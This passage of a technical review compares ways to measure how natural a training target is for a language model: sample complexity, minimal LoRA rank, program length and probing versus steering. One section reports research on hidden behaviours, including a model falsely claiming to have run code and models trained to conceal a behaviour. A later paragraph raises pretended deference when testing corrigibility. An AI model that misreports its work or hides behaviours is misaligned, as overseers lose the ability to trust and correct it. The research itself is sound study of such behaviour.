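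The number of examples needed also depends on the learning algorithm. Solving linear equations recovers a parity rule on d input bits from about d examples, but Hahn and Rofin's results suggest that ordinary transformer training rarely finds such rules at all.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, object that sample complexity does not cleanly separate drawing out something a model already has from teaching it something new. In both cases, the model can start with the same poor performance and improve with more data. They also show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty. If 1,024 rules are equally plausible and one example excludes all but one of them, that example provides 10 bits. The number of examples can therefore be a poor guide to how much the model had to learn.

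Their alternative, excess description length (EDL), is easier to compute than SDL because it replaces the chosen tolerance with the loss the finished model actually reaches:

EDL = (total loss on the n examples, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on new data)

The first term comes from the training log and the second from a test set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets the same area, between the learning curve and the level where it settles, as the length of a description of the trained predictor.

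EDL is only useful alongside the final loss. Alone, it can mislead a trainer who ranks targets by it, because a target the model never learns can score the same as one it had already mastered. If a model never learns C and keeps guessing, it loses about 1 bit on every choice between a cautious and an ordinary answer, both during training and at the end, so the difference is zero. Donoway and colleagues note that random labels give an EDL near zero for this reason.

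### From prior probability to a number of examples

In the Bayesian account of prompting, a natural target is one with a high prior probability. A standard result in learning theory, often called the Occam bound, converts a prior probability into a number of training examples. The derivation is short:

1. Give every rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1.
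2. If h is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it fits m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. Accept a total probability δ of being misled, and allot each rule the share δP(h). The chance in step 2 is within that share once m is at least [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.
4. Let the learner choose the most probable rule that fits every example. The target T fits them all, so the chosen rule is at least as probable as T and needs no more examples than T would.

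With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is therefore at most ε after

m = [ln(1/P(T)) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples. Take ε = δ = 0.05. A target with a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ needs about (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05 = 337 examples, and one with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 1,446. Each further bit of improbability adds about 14.

This is much slower than prompting, where a single example seemed able to supply 2 bits of evidence. It is slower because the bound has to cover the rival rules that are hardest to rule out. A rule that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs disagrees with the target about once in 20 examples, and the other 19 provide no evidence against it.

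The derivation supports the idea that less natural targets need more data, but several of its assumptions fail for neural networks. Gradient descent follows a path from the pretrained weights instead of searching through all the rules for the most probable one that fits, so it may never reach a rule such as C, however many examples support it. Real labels also contain mistakes, so the correct rule may not fit every example.

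Nobody knows the prior either. If all settings of an adapter are equally likely, a rule's prior is the total probability of the settings that produce its behaviour, which is impractical to calculate because there are so many of them. Using the probability of a single setting instead greatly overestimates the number of examples needed. A rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers, or 1,048,576 bits at 16 bits each, and the bound is then about 14.5 million examples, whereas trainers manage with a thousand.

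The bound also assumes that the model is tested on inputs like its training examples, and this assumption matters more for fidelity. A model trained only on medical questions can satisfy the bound after learning A (caution everywhere). Adding ordinary questions may not help, because if they make up 3 percent of the mix, a model that learned A has an error of 3 percent and still passes at ε = 0.05. To count the examples needed for fidelity, an experimenter has to measure L on inputs where the target and its rival disagree.

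### How small the change to the weights can be

One can also measure how much of the model has to change, instead of counting examples. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where the matrices B and A are unrelated to the targets. If W has d rows and k columns, a rank-r adapter uses a d by r matrix B and an r by k matrix A, which gives it r(d + k) trainable parameters. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable parameters.

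At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so a hidden state h produces the output

Wh + b(a·h)

The adapter measures how far h points along a and adds that much of b, so, unlike a steering vector, it adds an amount that depends on the input. To produce B (the target), a could detect medical questions and b could make the answer cautious. Each additional unit of rank adds another such pair. The argument for minimal rank is that it counts the new connections the target needs in each matrix when the model already has the parts.

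Let s(r) be performance on new inputs after training at rank r, s₀ performance before training, and s_full performance after full fine-tuning. The minimal rank for a share q is

r(q) = min{r : (s(r) − s₀) / (s_full − s₀) ≥ q}

A trainer might set q at 0.9. Dividing by the gain from full fine-tuning accounts for differences in how well each target can be learned, but it can also make targets that no training can instill look natural. If full fine-tuning raises accuracy on C from 50 to 52 percent and training at rank 1 does the same, the minimal rank of C is 1. The absolute score therefore has to meet a threshold as well.

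### How little is enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In supervised training on two large datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then slowed, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

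Rank-1 LoRA still trains about 3 million numbers when applied to every matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can train far fewer. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest directions of each weight matrix, mixes them with fixed random matrices, and trains only the coefficients of the mixture, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent.

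The gain may partly reflect the form of the answers. Morris and colleagues also quote an earlier score of 88.2 percent on GSM8K for the same untrained model under a different setup, which would leave training little room to improve the score. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only changed its style, for example by making answers longer. If so, the target still counts as natural because it needs only a change of style, but the result is little evidence about targets that require something new.

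On a set of six mathematics benchmarks, full fine-tuning raised the same model's average from 40.3 to 55.2 percent. The smaller updates did as follows:

| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50.1 | 66 percent |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87 percent |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95 percent (94.6) |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91 percent |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96 percent |

A threshold of 94 percent of the gain requires 392 numbers, while 95 percent requires 100,352. A difference of 0.2 points in the average score, which could easily be noise, changes the result by a factor of 256. Reporting the whole curve avoids this sensitivity to the threshold.

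### What else changes the answer

The size of the adapter needed for a given target can depend heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84 percent with 120. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match the performance of reinforcement learning.

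Both studies explain this by the amount of information in the training signal. In reinforcement learning of this kind, each answer earns one reward, which conveys at most about one bit. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. That is roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. A supervised example specifies every token of the answer but doesn't indicate which ones matter. If a cautious answer also uses semicolons, the adapter has to use some of its capacity to learn the semicolons.

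Minimal size under supervised training therefore depends partly on the data. A trainer who rewrites the cautious answers in the model's own style may lower it without changing the target. A low minimal size under reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee a low one under supervised training. Thinking Machines point out that a model that never earns a reward in reinforcement learning learns nothing, so the method can't score a behaviour that the model never produces.

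The results also depend on which layers the adapter changes. In Thinking Machines' tests, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's parameters. A rank-256 adapter on attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, even though the two had about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). An experimenter who adapts only the attention layers might therefore conclude that a target needs a higher-rank adapter when it actually needs an adapter on different layers.

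The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can cause a similar mistake. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Anyone who used the same rate for both would see LoRA perform worse and blame its rank. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, and a higher rank did not help.

The amount of training needed also depends on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models typically need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models for the same performance, and that larger models need fewer than smaller ones. One suspected reason for Qwen's advantage is that its pretraining included similar problems. Thinking Machines used Llama for their main reinforcement learning tests to avoid this advantage, but a measure of naturalness should include it, because the measure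 is supposed to reflect what a particular model learned in pretraining.

The amount of data also affects the rank needed. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens in another. Thinking Machines cite this work for the view that LoRA falls behind when the data set is close to pretraining scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats the required dimension as depending on the task's complexity, the size of the data set and its distance from the pretraining data. An experimenter comparing B with C by rank would therefore have to use the same number of examples for each.

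### Does rank separate one target from another?

If rank 1 is enough for most targets a trainer might consider, the minimum rank needed can't show which are more natural. Rank 1 is likely to be enough for behaviours like B. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 cautious answers of 300 tokens each. At about 1 bit per token, which Thinking Machines give as a typical loss, the answers contain 300,000 bits. They also cite experiments which found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could therefore hold about 6 million bits, enough to memorise the whole data set twenty times, whether the answers follow A, B or C. A higher rank might then make no difference to C, because the difficulty is finding the rule rather than storing it.

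Rank also measures the number of dimensions in an update, not how much information the model has to learn. Two rank-1 adapters may each hold 8,192 numbers, even if one needs precise values and the other's could all be rounded to −1 or 1 with no loss. Thirteen trained numbers at 16 bits each take only 26 bytes. Even for updates this small, Morris and colleagues found that fewer numbers at higher precision did better than more numbers at lower precision taking the same number of bytes. Some researchers limit the adapter's overall size, or norm, instead of its rank.

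A restriction finer than rank can separate targets that rank would not. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a random share of the available parameters, typically for 100 steps, and divided the resulting behaviour score by the score with all of them trained. They wanted to find behaviours that a model already has but shows only in rare circumstances. One of these was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not. With 5 percent of the adapter's parameters trained, the ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. The ratio was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had failed to find.

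The method also worked on seven models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned each of these models and the original Qwen3-14B on 200 examples of a related behaviour that they all rarely showed. The models with the hidden behaviour needed fewer trainable parameters to learn the related one, and the difference was clearest when 10 to 20 percent of parameters were trainable. This is good evidence that the size of the required update reflects something already present in the model, because the original model differed from the others only in lacking the earlier fine-tuning.

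The difference between hidden and unfamiliar behaviours appears only when the share of parameters trained is within a certain range. With too few parameters, a model learns neither kind of behaviour, and with all of them, it learns both. The range varies by behaviour. In a first set of experiments, the difference was largest at 3 to 10 percent for most behaviours, but at 10 to 50 percent for laziness, which meant completing only part of a list. Even the model trained to be lazy had trouble relearning laziness when only a small share of its parameters was trained, so using a single setting for all behaviours would have classed laziness as a behaviour that this model lacked.

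### Forecasting from small runs

Because they require fine-tuning on the target, sample complexity and minimal rank describe a training run better than they forecast one.

A defender can reply that short runs can forecast long ones. Thinking Machines found that loss fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. If loss is 1.0 after 100 steps and 0.9 after 200, the line predicts a further drop of 0.1 with each doubling, to 0.6 after 1,600 steps. A 200-step pilot would then forecast the result of a run eight times as long, and the trainer could repeat it for B, C and twenty other targets before choosing one.

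Pilots can also take less compute than ordinary training. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models from four families and replaced gradient descent with a search. The search tries values for at most a few numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next values. With one to four trained numbers, it matched or beat reinforcement learning. When the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained to answer correctly without random sampling, the search passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after 2,000 generated answers on average, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning. A trainer could run such a search for any target that a grader can score.

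Using the learning curve from a prompt would take even less compute, because it needs only a single pass through the model. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats this curve and the fine-tuning curve as codelengths of the same kind. However, Ghosh and colleagues found from correlations that the two kinds of learning can diverge as the number of examples grows.

Any short pilot may fail to show what happens later in training. Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical at the start, which made them suspect a bug. A pilot of 200 steps would not show that a low-rank adapter runs out of capacity after 800. LoRA also seems to need a higher learning rate in short runs, about 15 times that of full fine-tuning instead of 10. Donoway and colleagues point out that models often learn the format of the answers first, which makes the loss fall quickly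 whether or not they go on to learn the task. In a pilot for C, the model might quickly learn what a cautious answer looks like and then make no progress on when to give one. Thinking Machines say they "can't yet make accurate forecasts" of when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

A useful pilot would therefore measure the condition separately from the style, on inputs where the target and the alternatives disagree, and would continue until the curve for the condition starts to bend. This may take a few dozen examples for an easy target such as B. The curve for C may never bend, in which case the trainer would have only a lower bound on the training C needs, but that is still enough to rank C below B.

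### Whether few examples and low rank go together

In theory, the number of examples a target needs is connected to the size of the adapter it needs. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier upper bound in which the excess error grows, apart from logarithmic factors, with √(rd/n), where r is the rank, d the width of the matrix and n the number of examples, so doubling the rank requires doubling the examples to keep the bound fixed. But the bound concerns how well an adapter of a chosen rank generalises, and the paper notes that what a rank can express is a separate question from how much data it takes to learn it. The two measures could give different results for C if a small adapter can express the rule but training can't find it.

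No study seems to have measured both the number of examples and the minimal rank for the same broad set of targets. Kane and colleagues came close by varying the share of trained parameters and recording progress at regular steps for each behaviour. But they kept the number of distinct examples fixed within each experiment, and training for more steps on the same 200 or 450 examples does not show the effect of adding examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned on subsets of data and also trained adapters for the same three tasks (school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following). They converted both into bits to compare them, but three tasks are too few to show whether the two approaches rank tasks in the same order.

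## The view that one quantity, program length, lies behind the others

An experimenter might find that a target needs 100 training examples, a rank-1 adapter or a two-sentence prompt. These are in different units, so the experimenter can't tell from them which method adds the least to the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all into bits. They treat each method as a way to write a program that gets the model to do a task, and measure the task by the length of the shortest program that works. On this view, a target is natural if a trainer has to add only a few bits to what the model already contains.

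The measure was meant to settle a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. Supporters point out that a model can be adapted with few examples, few trained parameters or a short prompt. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning. Both sides could be right because nobody had defined "superficial".

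### Task complexity

A task T has a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution p over them, and a scoring function S(x, y) that grades output y for input x. A program's score is its average grade on inputs drawn from p. The complexity of T at performance δ is

C(T at δ) = min{length of P : score of P ≥ δ}

For school mathematics, S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program that scores 90 percent without any help would have to contain a working knowledge of English as well as arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. If the program can read a model's weights θ at no cost, it may be much shorter:

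C(T at δ | θ) = min{length of P with access to θ : score of P ≥ δ}

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ)

The reduction in program length from access to the model's weights can't be negative, because a program doesn't have to use them. It also can't exceed the compressed length of the weights by more than a constant, because a program without access to the model could include a compressed copy. The definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs where some errors are allowed.

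To rank targets for one model, a trainer needs only C(T at δ | θ), the number of bits still missing from the model. The trainer can therefore avoid estimating C(T at δ), which would require finding the shortest program that works without a model.

There is a theoretical reason to think that program length determines the other measures. Suppose each rule has a prior probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest program given the model. (The probabilities sum to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) Then a target whose program is 20 bits longer than a rival's starts 20 bits behind it in the Bayesian account of prompting. By the Occam bound, it also needs more training examples.

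It is uncertain whether neural networks have such a prior. The forum post *how complex are myopic imitators* assumes that training picks at random among the short programs that fit the data perfectly, with a preference for simpler ones. It acknowledges the objection that what gradient descent can reach may matter more than program length, but cites research in which simplicity was a strong predictor.

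### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python and do not count its libraries toward a program's length. The length is the size of the script plus the size of a file that holds the prompt, the training data or the adapter.

For prompts and data, the model itself does the compression through arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the whole interval and, at each token, keeps a part whose share of the current interval equals the probability the model gave that token. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final interval is 1/16 wide, and about 4 bits are enough to specify it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general length as approximately

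Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A decoder with the same model can repeat the steps and recover the text exactly. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), arithmetic coding is optimal in length, so the compressed length depends on how well the model predicts the text. Likelier answers therefore take fewer bits. This makes output likelihood, which GRAPE uses to choose training answers, part of program length.

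A prompting program decompresses its prompt and places it before each question. A data program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, and repeats. The data program is Voita and Titov's online code with the language model in place of the probe, except that it must include the questions as well as the answers.

An adapter program stores the trained numbers directly, at 16 bits each. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns the rank, r, and the number of bits per value, q, for each matrix, so the adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs takes q × r × (d_in + d_out) bits.

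The table compares some illustrative programs, leaving out their scripts:

| What the program stores | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction of 20 tokens | 20 × 3 bits | 60 |
| 100 examples of 50 tokens | 5,000 × 1 bit | 5,000 |
| A steering vector | 4,096 × 16 bits | 65,536 |
| A rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 8,192 × 16 bits | 131,072 |
| A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 million × 16 bits | 48 million |

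The 100 examples take about one twenty-sixth as many bits as the smaller adapter. Most of the saving comes from compression, since the same examples would take about 85,000 bits if every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary were equally likely. An adapter stays the same size however much data it is trained on, but the data program grows with every example. At 50 bits per example, it becomes the longer of the two at 2,622 examples.

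Only the finished program counts towards the length, even if finding it involves training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B from the end of their main pretraining stage. They tested these on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests simple instructions that a script can check, such as using no commas. They trained on subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples, trained adapters on full data sets of 37,000 to 395,000 examples, and tried prompts with and without a description of the task. They plotted the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score.

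Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. The scripts for prompting take 3,704 bits, so if this program used prompting, its compressed prompt added only 654 bits. On translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

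The next 6.2 points required a program about 275 times as long. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, and even the longest programs did not improve much on this.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small data sets at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. This supports the idea that the methods estimate a common quantity, because each gives the best known estimate over part of the same curve.

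Earlier researchers found that training only the output layer gave poor results on mathematical reasoning, and argued that such reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the programs were both long and inaccurate. An output layer for 100,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. A far shorter program can do better by changing the model elsewhere, so the poor score shows that the output layer is a bad place to make the change. The same goes for linear probes, which also test only what a linear layer can read out.

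Compressing a full fine-tuning run to 1 bit per weight is wasteful too. For SmolLM3, that comes to 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training set.

### How post-training shortens the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the GSM8K and IFEval measurements on randomly initialised and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. The best GSM8K score they got from Olmo3-7B was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining.

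Pretraining made good scores possible, but not always with a short program. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Its 3 billion weights take 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program was about as long as a complete fine-tuned copy of the model.

After the developers post-trained Olmo3-7B with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. The pretrained model had needed 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, so the necessary length fell by factors of roughly 500 and 2,500. Part of the drop may have come from practice, because the developers included training data for both tasks in post-training.

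Similarly, a chat model that already hedges its answers might need very few bits to learn A (caution on all questions), while the base model it was trained from needs many.

### How far the estimates are from the shortest program

No algorithm can calculate task complexity for every task, because Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of it and is uncomputable. Every measured length is an upper bound on the shortest length. If the shortest known program for B (caution on medical questions only) has 5,000 bits and the shortest known program for C (caution when the word count is even) has 50,000, C may still have a 2,000-bit program that nobody has found.

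The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take 208 bits, less than many prompts, though the script to build the rest of the adapter would take more. With Qwen3-8B, training a single number raised the GSM8K score by about 5 points, to nearly 82 percent, and training 13 raised it to 94.7 percent. The finding that adapters are best only at the longest lengths may therefore be limited to ordinary LoRA.

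These tiny updates may also depend on a good match between model and task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that one training example can work as well as a whole data set, and found that many such results occur only when the model is already well suited to the task. The program-length view predicts this pattern, but the pattern also means that success on GSM8K is a poor guide to how many bits a less familiar target would take.

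Counting 16 bits for every trained number also overstates the length. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence contains 704 bits that the model can't predict, so any saving in codelength must come from what the adapter has stored. On a small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter above would hold 16,000 to 20,000 bits instead of 131,072. Some of that information is also unrelated to the target. When they trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, it stored about three times as much information specific to the examples under supervised training as under reinforcement learning, at the same accuracy.

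*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) measured how far a trained adapter can be compressed while keeping 90 percent of its benefit. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.41 bits per trained number were enough. At that rate, the same rank-1 adapter would take about 3,400 bits, fewer than the 100 examples take. The paper tested rank-16 adapters, which are probably more compressible, but the example shows how the choice of encoding can reverse a comparison.

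The compression method also matters. At about 1 bit per number, one method kept 86 percent of the benefit and another kept 3 percent, even though the second reproduced the weights slightly more accurately. Some of the bits can be harmful. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct answers but reasoning taken from other problems, and its GSM8K score fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the adapter raised the score to 82.9 percent.

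They also tried to predict the compressed size before training, since such a prediction would itself be a measure of naturalness. For each training example, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which the example would push the pretrained weights, and summarised how varied these directions were. This summary ranked data sets well on Mistral-7B (a rank correlation of 0.92) and moderately on Qwen2.5-7B (0.59). But when they fixed the formula and tested it on new sets of measurements, the correlations were −0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.4 for Qwen3-8B and +0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody can yet reliably predict the compressed size from the data and the model alone.

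### What a program is allowed to do

The definition of task complexity lets a program use any code, so C is a very simple task for a program with access to the model, although it may be hard for a transformer to learn from examples. A 28-character (224-bit) line of Python such as `if len(q.split())%2==0:q=c+q` counts the words in question q and, if the number is even, adds an instruction c to answer cautiously.

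A trainer could exclude this solution by allowing only programs that change the weights. The resulting program length would be a better guide to fine-tuning, but it would depend on the training algorithm and the type of adapter, as sample complexity and minimal rank do. Program length would then give these measures a common unit but would no longer explain them.

Task complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to another general-purpose language changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every task. This guarantee is useful when tasks differ by millions of bits, but B and C might differ by only a few hundred. An experimenter could remove more than that by tidying a 3,704-bit script, and a library with a built-in test for even word counts would shorten the program for C.

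As with sample complexity, changing the required score can reverse a ranking. Suppose a 60-bit instruction to be cautious on medical questions gets B right 90 percent of the time, but reaching 97 percent takes 1,000 labelled borderline cases, or 50,000 bits. C's line of code and its instruction might take 284 bits at either score, which would make B simpler at 90 percent and C simpler at 97 percent.

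### Skills, goals and rivals

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary skills, namely mathematics, translation and instruction following. A goal is harder to score because it is a disposition that should hold across many situations. To score corrigibility, an experimenter would need inputs that give the model some reason to resist correction, and a grader who can distinguish real deference from pretended deference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest one use in safety research, which is to measure how much information an openly released model contains about a dangerous task. If I is low, releasing the weights does little to make the task easier.

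A more basic fault is that the score covers only inputs drawn from p. If p contains only medical questions, A and B are the same task by this definition, and so have the same complexity.

The remedy is to add inputs on which the target and its rival disagree. If these inputs are only a small share of the test, a program that follows A can still pass, so it is safer to score medical and non-medical questions separately and require δ on both.

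The stricter test cannot make the shortest program shorter, since any program that passes it would also pass the test on medical questions alone. The increase in length may be small. Adding "only on medical questions" to a prompt might take 15 bits, and adding 20 ordinary examples of 50 tokens each to a data set might take about 1,000 bits.

Testing takes more work. Estimating a score near 90 percent to within 3 points, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 384 graded answers. Twenty rivals would take about 7,700, and the experimenter would have to repeat the test for each candidate program. The experimenter also has to think of every rival beforehand, because a program that follows an unlisted one may still pass.

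## Whether probing and steering pick out the same targets

If all the measures reflected a single quantity, such as program length, they would rank targets in the same order. Probing and steering are the easiest pair to compare because both work on the hidden states of a frozen model, which probing reads and steering shifts.

Researchers disagree about how closely probing and steering results should match. Some expect a model to have one linear representation of each concept, which works for both reading and steering. Others expect many concepts to allow only one of the two. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions. One is whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best direction for steering towards it. The other is whether the concepts that are easy to read are also easy to steer. For ranking targets, the directions can differ as long as probing and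 steering put the concepts in the same order.

### How one representation can have two directions

Park, Choe and Veitch made the best-known argument for a single representation. According to the summary in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a concept has one vector for reading, tied to the model's output weights, and another for steering, which is added to the hidden states. A "causal inner product" unifies the two.

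An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary one multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A more general one is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy

where M is a suitable symmetric matrix. Let s be the steering vector for a concept. Its inner product with a hidden state h is sᵀMh, and an ordinary probe gets the same number with the weights w = Ms. So a single representation can give two vectors that point in different directions, with M converting one into the other.

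Different directions for probing and steering therefore don't refute the theory. A concept that is easy to read but impossible to steer, or the reverse, would be a more serious problem for the theory.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

Write Δμ for the usual steering vector, the mean difference between texts with the concept and texts without it. The within-class covariance Σ_W records how much the hidden states vary among texts of the same class and which coordinates vary together. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, the best linear probe is

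w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

This points the same way as Δμ if the variation is equal in every direction, but usually not otherwise.

Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates. The first is 2 higher on average for medical questions than for others. The second reflects the length of the question and has the same average in both groups. Within each group, longer questions also score higher on the first coordinate. Let each coordinate have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the other. Then Δμ = (2, 0), and the formula gives w = (5.56, −4.44), which points in the same direction as (1, −0.8).

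The probe gives question length a negative weight even though length is unrelated to medicine. Subtracting length cancels the part of the first coordinate that comes from it, which makes medical questions easier to pick out. But adding (1, −0.8) to a hidden state moves it towards both "medical" and "short". If only movement along Δμ affects the model's behaviour, a push along the probe direction has 78 percent of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ.

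Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study the directions between these two extremes with the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A λ of zero gives the best probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the directions compare as follows:

| λ | Direction | Classification error | Effect of a push of fixed length |
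|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 5 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 8 percent | 93 percent |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 14 percent | 99.7 percent |
| very large | (1, 0) | 16 percent | 100 percent |

With real models, an experimenter has to use a λ above zero. Σ_W has thousands of rows and columns, and it has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer examples than it has rows.

To get from the probe back to the mean difference, Sadeghi and Becker use an older result from brain imaging, which shows that multiplying the best probe by the covariance of all the hidden states gives a vector along Δμ. In the example, with equally many medical and other questions, the total covariance has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), whose length component is zero. Given the covariance, the two directions therefore contain the same information about the concept.

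### Where each works best in real models

Sadeghi and Becker tested these directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their main concepts were truthfulness, represented by true and false answers to trick questions, and sentiment, represented by positive and negative reviews. For each of 13 values of λ, and for the mean difference, they measured how well the direction classified new texts. They then added the same direction to the hidden states and measured how far it moved the model towards true answers or positive words. They compared the directions at steering strengths that had the same side effect on neutral sentences.

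At the main layer, a little before the middle of each model, probing worked best when λ was near τ, the average variance per coordinate. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 there and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths, the best steering range either overlapped the best probing range or lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Because overlaps counted as successes, this figure shows how consistent the order is but gives little information about how far apart the two ranges are.

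The difference matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them did 27 to 56 percent better. But the sentiment directions came from reviews, and the steering tests used different text. With matched texts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

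They also tried a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer to a factual question. The best probe and the mean difference had about the same effect in Qwen and Gemma, and the mean difference worked somewhat better in Llama. A probe direction is therefore sometimes a good steering vector, but not always. If steering along the probe direction has little effect on a model, the experimenter should try the mean difference before concluding that the target is unnatural.

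These results are weak evidence about rankings because they cover only two or three concepts. They also cover only probes calculated from the formula above, and training a probe by logistic regression on fewer examples than coordinates may produce yet another direction.

### Whether a concept carries over to another model

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a direction from one model should work in another after translation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without truthfulness or sentiment labels.

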